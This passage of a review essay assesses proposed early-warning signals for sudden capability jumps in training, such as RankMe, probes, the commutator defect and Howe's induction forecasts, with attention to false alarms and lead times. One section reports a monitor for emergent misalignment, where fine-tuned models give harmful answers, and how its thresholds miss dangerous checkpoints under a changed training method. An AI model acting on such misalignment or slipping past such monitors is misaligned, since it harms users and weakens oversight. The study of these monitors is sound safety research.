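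An alarm raised at step 1,000 of every run, without measuring anything, would have matched RankMe's 100 percent on the hard tasks. RankMe collapses at about the same time on every task, and Billa divided the tasks into easy and hard by when the models learned them, so any task learned well after step 1,000 must come after the collapse.

RankMe also collapsed when no ability followed. The smallest model never reached 50 percent on two-digit by two-digit multiplication in 100,000 steps, so an alarm based on the collapse would have been false. The only other model that failed to learn a task was the largest, on the same multiplication task. That case is less informative because Billa stopped the run at step 18,000, while other sizes needed 43,000 to 56,000 steps to learn the task.

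Since the collapse happens everywhere, a forecaster might look at its depth or at the recovery afterwards. In an earlier version of the paper, the lowest value of RankMe correlated with the order in which models learned the tasks, but most of this correlation came from the difference between easy and hard tasks. When Billa compared pairs of easy tasks, the lowest values put only 52 percent of them in the right order, which is close to chance. Tasks that models learned later also showed a larger recovery, but a harder task gives RankMe more time to recover, and the speed of the recovery did not predict the order.

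One earlier version also compared 13 geometric quantities, and none preceded the ability in more than 69 percent of cases across all model sizes. Even the best would need a test on new runs, as would any signal chosen after the fact.

On modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2 in models of every size. Billa connects this with the trigonometric mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found, in which numbers lie on a circle, which spans two dimensions. The connection is doubtful because RankMe reached its minimum thousands of steps before the models could do modular arithmetic, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used ten directions, not two.

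The choice of layer also matters. RankMe fell furthest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa examined, so monitoring only an early layer would have missed much of the change. An earlier version of the paper reports that RankMe reached a minimum of 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last layer of a four-layer model working on modular arithmetic.

### Answers in the hidden states and in the log-probabilities

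To test whether the changing hidden states contained useful information, Billa trained linear probes to predict the correct next token from them. The probes often predicted correct answers that the model did not yet give. In the smallest model, according to an earlier version of the paper, the multiplication probe's accuracy rose from 39 percent before training to 59 percent just before the model acquired the ability. For addition, it rose from 47 to 65 percent.

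A high probe score alone would have been a poor warning signal. On the task of comparing two numbers, the probe scored 96 percent before the network had any training. Alain and Bengio found with images that a probe can extract a lot of information from the random features of an untrained network, so only an increase in the score could be evidence of learning.

The comparison between probe and model also favours the probe, because the probe predicts one token at a time while the model has to get the whole answer right. Part of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore come from the all-or-nothing scoring of the model's answers.

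A forecaster could also have seen the improvement in the model's outputs. The log-probability of the correct answer crossed a midpoint threshold 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50 percent. Accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 percent at that point, so Billa does not count crossing the log-probability threshold as acquiring the ability, but it is a useful warning because it happens before the model can do the task.

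Measuring RankMe is justified only if it gives earlier warning than log-probabilities do. When Billa dated the abilities by the earliest log-probability threshold, RankMe's signal came first in 0 percent of cases. A team that recorded log-probabilities would have had at least as much warning without measuring any hidden states.

Because log-probability improves before accuracy, RankMe has a shorter lead over log-probability than over accuracy. If RankMe changes at step 1,000, log-probability at 1,500 and accuracy at 7,000, the lead is 500 steps over log-probability and 6,000 over accuracy. An earlier version of the paper started from the same premise but wrongly concluded that the lead over log-probability must be longer.

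However, log-probability would also have given the false alarm on two-digit multiplication. In an earlier version, it crossed its threshold at step 1,500 in the smallest model, which never got half of the answers right. The crossing may still have reflected real progress, but a forecast that accuracy would soon pass 50 percent would have been wrong.

### RankMe in Pythia

Billa also measured RankMe in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Their hidden states collapsed and recovered in the same way. On the easy benchmarks, performance improved at the same time as RankMe changed, but on a logical deduction task in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the two changes were about 49,000 steps apart. Billa concludes that the pattern found in small models can continue in larger ones if the task is hard enough.

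This lead depends heavily on how the event is defined. It appears to run from the collapse near step 1,000 to step 50,000, when the model answered 24 percent of the questions correctly. The model reached 50 percent, the criterion for the small models, only at step 143,000. Under that criterion, the lead would be about 142,000 steps, almost the whole training run. The precision of the 24 percent score is unclear because Billa does not state how many questions the task contains. A separate set of simple syllogisms contains 26 questions.

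RankMe also collapsed on the deduction task in the 410-million-parameter model, although that model's score peaked at 28 percent. The collapse was a false alarm if acquiring the ability means reaching 50 percent accuracy, but if 24 percent is enough, the smaller model acquired the ability too. The result on the larger model counts as a successful warning only if both models are judged by the same criterion.

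In an earlier version of the paper, Billa reached a different conclusion about Pythia. That version used five sizes of small transformer and concluded that warning signals for particular tasks do not carry over to ordinary language-model training, because its data are not built around those tasks. Billa analysed 17 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model for that version. The current version covers 72 and includes the deduction task, so the more optimistic conclusion rests on one task in one model.

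The small-model results also changed between versions. One earlier version reported that the smallest model needed 9,000 steps to learn to sort five numbers, and classed sorting as a hard task. The current version reports 1,100 steps and classes sorting as easy. Because the 100 percent rate applies only to hard tasks, such changes affect which results count towards it.

Billa suggests using a small model as a guide to a larger one. The rank correlation between the RankMe patterns of the smallest and largest Pythia models was above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints. The order of the test sets hardly changed, with general text near the top and arithmetic near the bottom, which may partly reflect how varied the text in each set is. A small model could thus help a team predict a larger model's RankMe pattern, but not necessarily its capabilities.

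### When hidden states can split into clusters

RankMe measures how many directions the hidden states use, and the ratio in *Feature Lottery?* measures whether those states have spread out enough to form separate clusters. The same ratio reacted to a disturbance in the training of an image network while the training loss stayed within its usual noise.

To calculate it, Fuming Yang fits a mixture of K round clusters of equal width to the hidden states while the network trains. The fitting does not affect the network. The width of the clusters determines their precision β, which is one divided by their variance, so narrow clusters have a high precision. Suppose that all K cluster centres start at the same point. Whether they stay together depends on λ, the variance of the hidden states in the direction in which they vary most. The centres become unstable when the following quantity turns negative:

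(β/K) · (1 − β · λ)

Cluster centres tend to move apart when the clusters' precision β, the inverse of their variance, exceeds the critical value βc = 1/λ, making the ratio β/βc greater than 1. For example, if λ is 4, the critical precision is 0.25. Clusters with a variance of 5 have a precision of 0.2 and a ratio of 0.8, so their centres stay together. Clusters with a variance of 2 have a precision of 0.5 and a ratio of 2, so their centres separate. Neither calculation requires labels or test answers.

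In a network learning modular arithmetic, the ratio passed 1 within about 40 steps. By step 100, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy began to rise, the ratio was already enough to place the network in the long plateau that precedes grokking. Yang explains that the crossing marks when the single-cluster arrangement becomes unstable, but the network may take a long time to leave it, just as a pencil balanced on its tip may not fall immediately.

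Across six settings, the time until the network left the plateau was proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay multiplied that time by about 2.3. None of the three runs without weight decay left the plateau.

These three runs are the natural test of whether the ratio gives false alarms. *Feature Lottery?* says that networks trained without weight decay can remain on a plateau with the ratio already above 1, and it places the wait after the crossing. This implies that the ratio also crossed 1 in the three failed runs, although the theory alone does not establish this for each one. If it crossed in all three, an alarm based on the crossing would have gone off in every run, whether or not the network later generalised.

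Even in successful runs, a crossing at step 40 gives little information about when the jump will happen. The weight decay setting is more informative, and the experimenter knows it before training starts. The ratio would improve a forecast only if its later values distinguished between runs that have the same weight decay but differ in outcome or in the timing of the jump.

The ratio may be more useful for detecting damage. When Yang trained an image network with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images, and let its hidden states gradually collapse, the ratio changed eight epochs before clustering accuracy did. Because the network already has the ability that might be lost, a team could compare the ratio with its value in healthy training.

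### Predicting which features and tasks will develop

*Feature Lottery?* also contains a forecast, but it concerns individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks hidden states into a large set of directions, called atoms, only a few of which are active for any token. Yang trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of a fully trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model and measured each atom's purity, which is how consistently it responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns.

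An atom's purity at step 1,000 of 20,000 partly predicted its final purity. The tenth of atoms with the highest purity at that step ended with an average purity of 0.82, and the lowest tenth ended with 0.47, compared with 0.22 by chance. Across all atoms, the rank correlation between early and final purity was 0.41, so the prediction works better for the extremes than for a typical atom. The result shows that early measurements can predict which atoms will become easy to interpret, but the Pythia model itself did not change during the experiment and so gained no ability.

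In 2026, researchers used function vectors to predict the learning curves of composite tasks, which combine simpler ones. A function vector summarises what a model's attention heads contribute when the prompt demonstrates a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding the vector to the hidden states in another prompt can make the model perform the same task. The predictions reached a mean R² of 0.68 to 0.84, where 1 would mean that they explained all the variation in the real curves.

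The researchers held out tasks, so this result is about predicting one task's learning curve from those of other tasks. To test whether the method can forecast later training, they would also have to hold out the later part of training and calculate every vector from checkpoints before the new ability appears. They would also need to compare the method with a simple baseline, such as predicting the average curve for every new task. This baseline might already give a fairly high R², because many learning curves rise at similar times and have similar shapes.

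### The local learning coefficient

The remaining signals describe the loss around the network's weights. The local learning coefficient, λ̂, measures how quickly the set of nearby weights with a low loss shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If ε is the permitted increase in loss above its minimum, the volume of this set is roughly

volume(ε) ∝ ε^λ̂

For a network with a single weight w and a loss of w², the weights with a loss of at most ε lie between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the minimum is flatter, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the coefficient is 1/4. A lower coefficient means more combinations of weights do almost equally well, and researchers interpret it as a simpler solution.

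Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a network with many weights, so they estimate it by moving the weights at random near their current values and recording how much the loss rises on average. Billa took 500 such steps at each checkpoint, discarded the first 100, and used the other 400.

In a small transformer trained on text, Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the coefficient coincided with changes in behaviour. According to Billa, Cullen and colleagues found in 2026 that during grokking the coefficient follows the network's move from one solution to another but does not predict it. A likely reason is that the coefficient describes the region where the weights currently lie, so it need not change until the network reaches a better solution elsewhere.

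Billa's experiment agrees with these findings. In an earlier version of the paper, the coefficient changed at the same checkpoint as behaviour in 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and after behaviour in the other one. Billa originally presented this result as a contrast with Hoogland and colleagues, but says in the current version that the two agree. Billa measured the coefficient only in the smallest model, with at least 100 steps between checkpoints, so a lead of a few dozen steps could have gone unnoticed, though one that short would have been of little use as a warning.

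Measures of the slope and curvature of the loss did not provide a clear alternative. The effective rank of the gradients, which measures how much the weight changes needed to reduce the loss vary across examples, changed before the ability appeared in 38 percent of cases. For every hard task in the smallest model, the largest curvature and a second measure of gradient diversity both changed before the ability appeared, but Billa found both too noisy to monitor. As with RankMe, a rate of 100 percent is easy to reach on tasks that models learn late, because any change early in training counts as coming first.

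### The commutator defect

Curvature can also make the order of training steps matter. The commutator defect measures this effect by taking two small batches of training data, A and B, and comparing the weights after a step on A followed by B with the weights after B followed by A:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η · g_A‖ · ‖η · g_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of weights, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the loss on the two batches at the starting weights. If neither gradient changes near the starting weights, the order of the batches makes no difference and the defect is zero.

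Suppose the only weight is θ = 3. The loss on A is θ²/2 and the loss on B is (θ − 2)²/2, so their gradients are θ and θ − 2. With η = 0.1, a step on A and then on B takes the weight from 3 to 2.7 to 2.63. In the other order, it goes from 3 to 2.9 to 2.61. The results differ by 0.02. Starting from 3, a step on A moves the weight by 0.3 and a step on B moves it by 0.1, so the defect is 0.02/(0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.67.

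Xu had earlier found that the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalised in modular arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tests this signal on two other tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands into actions, for instance "jump twice" into two jumps. In Dyck, it reads a sequence of brackets and gives the nesting depth at each point. The SCAN models trained on 2,048 commands, and the Dyck models on only 50 sequences.

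Every 100 to 500 steps, Xu measured the defect on five pairs of batches and took the median. The alarm went off when this median exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level, defined as the median of the first three measurements. The event to be predicted was a test accuracy of at least 98 percent at three evaluations in a row. Xu took the alarm rule from the work on modular arithmetic rather than inventing a new one for each task.

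The alarm came before the event in all 15 Dyck runs that generalised and in 11 of the 12 successful SCAN runs; the twelfth produced no usable alarm. At slow learning rates, the lead time was 90 to 97 percent of the time to generalisation. Xu's result is stronger than the visual similarity Notsawo and colleagues found between early oscillations and grokking, because Xu applied an explicit rule and counted how often it worked.

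For SCAN, Xu fitted this relationship between the lead time and the step t at which the network generalised:

lead = 0.149 · t^1.18

The fit's R² of 0.99 doesn't show that the alarm predicts when a run will generalise, because the lead time is calculated by subtracting the alarm step from t, so both sides of the formula depend on t. An alarm that went off at step 500 in every run would also produce an excellent fit. Its warning would cover 71 percent of training in a run that generalised at step 1,700 and over 99 percent in one that generalised at step 115,000, even though the alarm contained no information about either run.

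The formula also fails for slow runs. The slowest SCAN run generalised at about step 115,000, but the formula gives it a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training. For faster runs, the formula is ambiguous, since an alarm at step 1,500 is compatible with generalisation at about step 4,700 or about step 29,000. The learning rate could help to choose between the two, but the team knows that before training.

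It is harder to judge whether the defect gives false alarms, because the counts of 15 and 11 cover only runs that generalised. One of the 16 Dyck runs and one of the 13 SCAN runs failed to generalise, and two runs would be far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate even if both gave clear results.

The defect can also be expected to rise in some networks that only memorise, because its denominator contains the product of two gradients, which become small when a network fits its training data. In the example with one weight, moving the starting point from 3 to 2.1 leaves the difference between the two orders at 0.02 and the curvature of both losses unchanged. But the first steps now move the weight by 0.21 and 0.01, so the defect rises from 0.67 to about 9.5. In a real network, the curvature may shrink along with the gradients, which would offset the effect. To distinguish the explanations,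 a researcher would need to compare the defect in runs that generalise with the defect in runs that memorise equally well but never generalise.

Xu also tested whether the defect plays a causal role in generalisation. Changes to training that increased the defect made networks generalise about 32 percent sooner on SCAN and 50 percent sooner on Dyck. Stronger changes destabilised training on SCAN, and increasing the defect did not affect the timing in modular arithmetic. Suppressing the part of the gradient perpendicular to the main path of training delayed or prevented generalisation in all three tasks.

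These experiments suggest that grokking requires movement away from the main path, at least in small transformers. They also show that a larger defect does not always lead to earlier generalisation, so a forecaster who saw the defect rise in modular arithmetic could not assume that the rise itself would speed up generalisation.

### The path of the weights during training

The path the weights take during training can also provide a signal. A researcher saves the weights at regular intervals, subtracts the starting weights, and finds the direction that accounts for the most variation between the saved copies. The share of the variation along this direction, called PC1, is 100 percent if the weights move along one straight line and lower if they also move in other directions. In modular arithmetic, Xu found values of 68 to 83 percent.

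A team can calculate PC1 during training using only the checkpoints saved so far. PC1 began to fall before networks generalised in modular arithmetic and on Dyck, apparently because the weights had started to move in new directions. On SCAN, it fell only after the network had generalised. A team that chose PC1 as its alarm based on the first two tasks would have had no warning of the jump on SCAN.

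## How to test whether a signal forecasts a jump

Xu found out that PC1 gives no warning on SCAN only by trying it on a third task. A team that wants to rely on a signal can look for such weaknesses systematically, in seven steps:

1. Define the event as an absolute level of the ability.
2. Fix the signal, the alarm threshold and the prediction that follows from an alarm, and publish them with a date.
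3. Measure the lead time in every run that reaches the event.
4. Compare the signal with the best rule that uses only the model's outputs.
5. Count the false alarms in runs that never reach the event.
6. Turn each alarm into a range of steps, and count how often the event falls inside it.
7. Apply everything, unchanged and only once, to runs that nobody has looked at.

Howe carried out all seven steps for induction in small language models. Several of his early choices failed, so his paper also shows what goes wrong when a step is missing.

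### Fixing the event and the alarm

Howe twice defined the event as the point where a score reached 50 percent of the run's maximum, and both times outliers distorted the result. Suppose a score levels off at 6 nats, but a single noisy checkpoint reaches 12. The threshold then rises from 3 nats to 6, and the event moves to a much later step even though the model learned at the same speed. Howe switched to absolute criteria, such as 2 nats for OLMo. The criterion should also state whether the ability must last, because the 70-million-parameter Pythia model acquired induction and later lost it.

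The team then has to settle the whole alarm rule, including the formula for the signal, the test data, the threshold and how many checkpoints in a row must exceed it. Otherwise the team can adjust the rule to fit the runs it already has.

A threshold can produce a different rate of false alarms on new data than on the data used to choose it. In an example from finance, *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) chose thresholds on one set of data to allow 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per security per year. On new data, the same thresholds produced 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64, because the scores had a different distribution. A team should therefore report the rate it measured on new runs, not the rate it aimed for.

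Howe registered his rules by saving them in a public code repository before starting the runs they applied to. Each saved change, or commit, has a time stamp, but this does not show that the researcher followed the plan. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, registered a plan the same way before any of their 64 networks had finished training. They wanted to know whether the weights of independently trained networks become more or less alike when the networks grok.

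They amended the plan twice after the data existed, saved checkpoints up to 999 epochs later than planned, and left out several controls, including a calculation of how large an effect their test could detect. When they did this calculation afterwards, they found that their main test had no chance of detecting the changes they simulated. They disclose all of this and report the outcome as undetermined. A reader who relies on a repository registration has to compare the plan with the experiment.

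### Lead time and simpler rules

Howe's main test used 30 seeds at one setting. The previous-token head and the best loss threshold both had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the event, but the head led it by a median of 975 steps and the loss threshold by 50. The head's lead is about 15 percent of the time to the event.

Howe originally registered rank correlation as his only measure of success. The two rules tie on that measure, and he lists choosing it among his failures because it rewards nowcasts.

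The same problem occurs in larger models. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful material, such as risky financial advice. This can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It is an unwanted behaviour rather than an ability, but a team can test a warning signal for it in the same way.

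Their monitor measures how far the hidden states have moved along seven directions that represent traits such as honesty and power-seeking. It distinguishes dangerous checkpoints (those with more than 6 percent misaligned answers) from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.989, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one 98.9 percent of the time. A monitor based on the training loss reached only 0.763.

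But the median lead was zero. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a way to decide which checkpoints to test that takes little compute, not as advance warning. They measured every 10 steps, so they could have missed a shorter lead.

Another simple rule is to guess the same step every time. In Howe's 30 runs, the event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a guess of step 6,525 for every new seed would probably be wrong by less than 900 steps. The previous-token head is useful for forecasting only to the extent that it predicts the event more accurately than this guess.

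### Runs in which the ability never appears

If every run reaches the event, no alarm can be false. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) measures how far in advance several alarm rules signal the decline in text quality that occurs when models train on generated text. All the runs eventually degraded, so the experiment cannot estimate a false-alarm rate, as the paper acknowledges.

Including runs without a jump can completely change how well a signal appears to forecast one. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, predict grokking from a network's outputs. They record the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples and fit a linear model to how the distribution of these values changes over a short window. Their method raises an alarm when the fit's error exceeds ten times its baseline in two consecutive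 windows.

In a test on 17 runs with new seeds, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not, the alarm had an AUROC of about 0.93. It went off before or during grokking in 4 of the 5 runs that grokked, but also in 6 of the 12 that did not, a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. The median lead was 1,068 steps, with a 95 percent interval from 142 to 2,426.

| Alarm rule | Alarms in runs that grokked | Alarms in runs that did not |
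|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 times the baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

The AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a team monitoring a run has to choose one. The team would not be comfortable using any of these three.

Some negative runs occur naturally, like the seeds that failed in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that similar seed-dependent gains occur during the training of Pythia models when a model learns the attention pattern the task requires. Failed seeds are good negative runs because nobody interfered with them, but a team cannot control how many it gets.

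Howe therefore created his own negative cases, which are runs in which the ability should not emerge. A team can do this by removing the training data that would teach the ability, or by changing the architecture so that the mechanism cannot form. For induction, for example, the training data could exclude repetition that makes copying useful. The rest of the run stays as similar as possible to a normal one, so that a signal prone to false alarms is likely to produce one.

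Nghiem and colleagues ran a similar test with advice on extreme sports, fine-tuning each model on dangerous answers and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, the harmless runs moved the hidden states 65 and 72 percent as far as the dangerous ones did. A monitor that measured only distance might well have raised false alarms. Their monitor also uses the pattern across the seven traits, and it flagged only 0.9 percent of the safe checkpoints.

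### The language that produced false alarms

Howe trained his models on synthetic languages in which he controlled what determined the next token. In the simplest language, the next token depended only on the current one, except in repetitions, where induction helped predict it. A previous-token head had little use in that language except as part of the induction mechanism, so its formation was a fairly specific sign that induction was coming.

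Howe then designed a "trap" language to make his own rule fail. In this language, the next token depended on both the current token and the one before it, so a previous-token head could improve predictions even without induction. He blocked induction in 10 runs on this language, and the head still formed in all 10, so the rule gave a false alarm every time.

A negative run that tests an alarm properly has to reward the precursor without rewarding the ability, so designing one requires some understanding of both. The trap, a run of this kind, took several attempts to build. When the language was too hard to learn, training did not reward forming the head. When the language contained too much else to learn, induction did not appear within the training budget, even in runs where it was possible.

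To fix the rule, Howe added a second condition. The alarm now goes off only if the previous-token head has formed and, at the same checkpoint, a graded score of the model's behaviour, which registers partial progress, has risen. In a trap run without induction, the head forms but the score does not rise, so the alarm does not go off. With both conditions, there were no false alarms in 33 negative runs across both kinds of language, and in the trap language the alarms came in exactly the same order as the events.

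The combined alarm can't go off until both conditions are met, so it never gives more warning than the previous-token head alone. It also isn't a purely internal forecaster, because the model's outputs must already have begun to change. The output score would be an obvious alternative to the combined rule, although Howe writes that either condition alone gives false alarms in some settings.

The repair was also a response to the failure, so the trap runs may not be a fully independent test of it. A later test with new negative runs is better evidence, and it produced no false alarms either.

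### What zero false alarms can prove

A count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the rule raises a false alarm in a proportion q of negative runs, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Negative runs, all without a false alarm | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
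|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Howe learned the lesson in the first row from one of his grokking tests, where he tried to fit a threshold under a cap on false alarms with only one negative run. The fit was meaningless, so he later required a minimum number of negative runs. His 33 runs are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9 percent. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 held-out runs that stayed safe, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 22 percent.

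Even a false-alarm rate of 9 percent can produce nearly as many false alarms as true ones, because most abilities that a team monitors will not appear in a given run. Suppose the team watches for 20 abilities, of which 2 will appear. If it catches both, the other 18 still produce 18 × 0.09 ≈ 1.6 false alarms on average. If the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 82 percent. At a rate of 26 percent, the team should expect 4.7 false alarms.

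The bound applies only to runs like the ones in the test. If Howe had stopped at his first language, he could have collected hundreds of negative runs without learning anything about the trap. New kinds of negative run are therefore more useful than more runs of the same kind.

A study can count false alarms per checkpoint or per run, and the two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a signal has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint. Over 500 independent checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39 percent. A team deciding whether to interrupt a run needs the rate per run.

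How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text, in which avoiding misses took priority. A false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, whereas a miss means training a full model that leaks the text. The same reasoning applies to an alarm that triggers extra tests, but much less to one that stops an expensive run.

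### From an alarm to a range of steps

A forecast that induction will appear "soon" after the alarm can hardly be wrong. Howe made his predictions testable with conformal intervals, which take their width from the errors the rule made in earlier runs. The team applies the rule to n calibration runs, notes by how many steps each prediction missed and sorts these errors by size. To cover a proportion 1 − α of future events, it uses the k-th smallest error as the margin on either side of a new prediction, where

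k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose the rule predicts that the event will occur 975 steps after the alarm, and its errors in nine calibration runs were 20, 35, 40, 60, 75, 90, 110, 150 and 240 steps. For 90 percent coverage, k is 9, so the margin is the ninth-smallest error, 240 steps. An alarm at step 5,000 then gives a range from 5,735 to 6,215. With only eight calibration runs, k would still be 9, but there would be no ninth error, so the team could not give a 90 percent interval.

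The method works for any distribution of errors, as long as the new run resembles the calibration runs. Howe's first test met this condition because the new runs differed from the calibration runs only in their seeds. The event fell inside the interval for all 15 held-out seeds.

He then changed the training settings to find out what determines the gap between alarm and event. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, which also delays induction under the batch and context law, made it 2.35 times as long. At half the learning rate, a gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200, and the range in the example would end about 1,000 steps too early. Predicting the gap as a fixed number of steps therefore works only while the pace of training stays the same.

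When Howe pooled 80 runs with both languages and all his settings, he found that the gap was a fairly stable share of the whole journey. The combined alarm typically went off after 84.3 percent of the time to the event, with a range from 73.9 to 89.8 percent. This gives the rule

event ≈ 1.19 × alarm, with a range from 1.11 × alarm to 1.36 × alarm

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the event should therefore occur between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely near 5,950. He cannot yet explain why the alarm comes when it does. He hypothesizes that different things the model could learn compete for the same weight updates, so anything that delays induction proportionally lengthens the gap between the alarm and the event.

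The limits of this range are almost exactly the smallest and largest ratios among the 80 runs. A new run from the same mixture would have only a 2/81 chance, or about 2.5 percent, of falling outside it. But the range is fairly wide. Its upper end is 1.23 times its lower end, while in the 30 runs at one setting, the latest event came at 1.31 times the step of the earliest. For a new seed at a familiar setting, the rule would therefore predict the step only slightly more precisely than the constant guess does. The rule is more useful when the settings change and the usual step is unknown.

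### Testing on unseen runs

Howe found the 1.19 rule retrospectively, by analyzing finished runs. He then fixed and registered the range before training five new models at a learning rate he had not used before. In all five, the event fell inside the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the step of the alarm. He had earlier tested the fixed gap in the same way on two unseen configurations.

| Test | Prediction | Events inside the range |
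|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds at the original setting | Fixed gap | 15 of 15 |
| First unseen configuration | Fixed gap | 10 of 10 |
| Second unseen configuration | Fixed gap | 9 of 10 |
| Unseen learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm | 5 of 5 |

The forecasts in the three blind tests covered 24 of 25 events, but the tests did not all use the same rule. Howe later concluded that the fixed gap had worked in the first two only because the new configurations happened not to change the pace of training. If the events came at about the usual steps, guessing the same step every time might have done well too. Only the five runs in the last row test the final rule. By the same calculation as for false alarms, 5 out of 5 is compatible with a true coverage as low as 55 percent.

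A team should use its test runs only once. If it changes the rule after seeing the results and tests it again on the same runs, those runs have become calibration runs. If each version of a useless rule has a 30 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of three versions passes is about 66 percent.

An alarm rule can behave differently on another set of seeds even if nobody has tuned it. Wang and colleagues chose theirs by a rule of thumb, without tuning it on their data. On the new seeds, it gave false alarms in half of the negative runs. On an older group of seeds, it gave almost no alarms and missed every run that grokked. Either group alone would have given a misleading picture of the rule's sensitivity and its false alarm rate.

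Thresholds are especially unreliable when the training method changes. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on runs that trained a small set of added weights, then applied it to runs that changed all the weights. It still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed about 22 percent of the dangerous checkpoints instead of 2 percent. In the new runs, the hidden states moved as far in 10 steps as they had in about 60 steps of the earlier runs.

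### What did not work

Howe had less success with grokking than with induction. Of the four results that met his criteria for giving up a claim, three came from grokking. In the algorithmic tasks, no rule could forecast generalisation with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, because some runs that never generalised showed a stronger signal than the runs that did. Thresholds fitted in one domain failed in another. A label-free probe, which required no correct answers, failed when he tried to confirm it. In the fourth result, he could not trace the gap in the language models to any single external clock.

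In manufactured runs, a signal can respond to the intervention rather than to the ability. The label-free probe failed for this reason. It seemed to forecast grokking, but it was responding to the change Howe had made to the training. The companion paper *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) describes interventions of this kind, in which he added a term to the training loss that encourages a network to represent certain inputs alike. When he grouped numbers by size, which is the wrong structure for the task, only 1 of 15 networks generalised, and with random groups, 0 of 20 did.

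Such a term changes the hidden states directly, so a signal computed from them can distinguish blocked runs from normal ones even if it contains no information about the future. A team can guard against this by using several different methods to produce runs that don't gain the ability, or by applying the same intervention to some runs that do. It should also label each run by its actual outcome rather than the intended one, since one of the 15 networks meant to be blocked generalised anyway.

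The abstract of Howe's forecasting paper says that timing can be forecast both in grokking and in small language models. These failures make the claim about grokking much weaker than the claim about small language models.

### How strong the evidence is

Howe's results on induction are the most complete test of a capability forecast so far. They include negative runs, a comparison with the loss, and predictions he registered in advance. He also published results that weakened his own claims, which makes selective reporting less likely. But he worked alone, and because his registrations are in his own repository, nobody outside the project can verify that he published every run.

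The language-model tests also cover only one ability, in two-layer models trained on synthetic languages. The spread between the 30 seeds exceeded the registered minimum for a meaningful test by only 0.01. The calibration on these seeds was not blind, although the three later tests were.

Public models trained on ordinary text provide some support. The previous-token head formed before induction in all seven models Howe tested from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. His predictions for Pythia were less successful. The head formed earlier than he expected, but the loss was also a better signal than he expected, which reduces the advantage of looking inside the network.

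These models can't be used to test the final rule, because their checkpoints are too far apart to measure the ratio between alarm and event, and because they include no negative runs.

No independent replication of Howe's forecasts seems to have appeared yet, which is not surprising for a paper from September 2026. Wang and colleagues and Nghiem and colleagues also score alarms on held-out runs, but they use different signals for different events. A replication would need little compute because Howe's models are so small. It would be most informative if it tested the 1.19 rule on more blind runs and used trap languages designed by someone who wants the rule to fail.

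## How far ahead internal signals could warn, and what limits them

Howe's combined alarm typically came when 84 percent of the time to the event had already passed, so there is room for an earlier warning. How early a signal is depends on the measure it is compared with. In Billa's experiments, RankMe changed thousands of steps before accuracy did on the hard tasks, but it never changed before the log-probability of the correct answer did.

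The choice of plot can hide this comparison. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a post that accompanies a research paper, follows a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a copying task. The model sees a string of numbers and has to complete an unfinished repetition of it. The probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. The post rightly concludes that an all-or-nothing metric did not cause this jump. But an earlier rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 would look flat on a plot of probabilities, even though it adds 4.6 nats to the log-probability. The model's outputs may therefore have contained a warning that the plot does not show.

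### Progress while the loss stays flat

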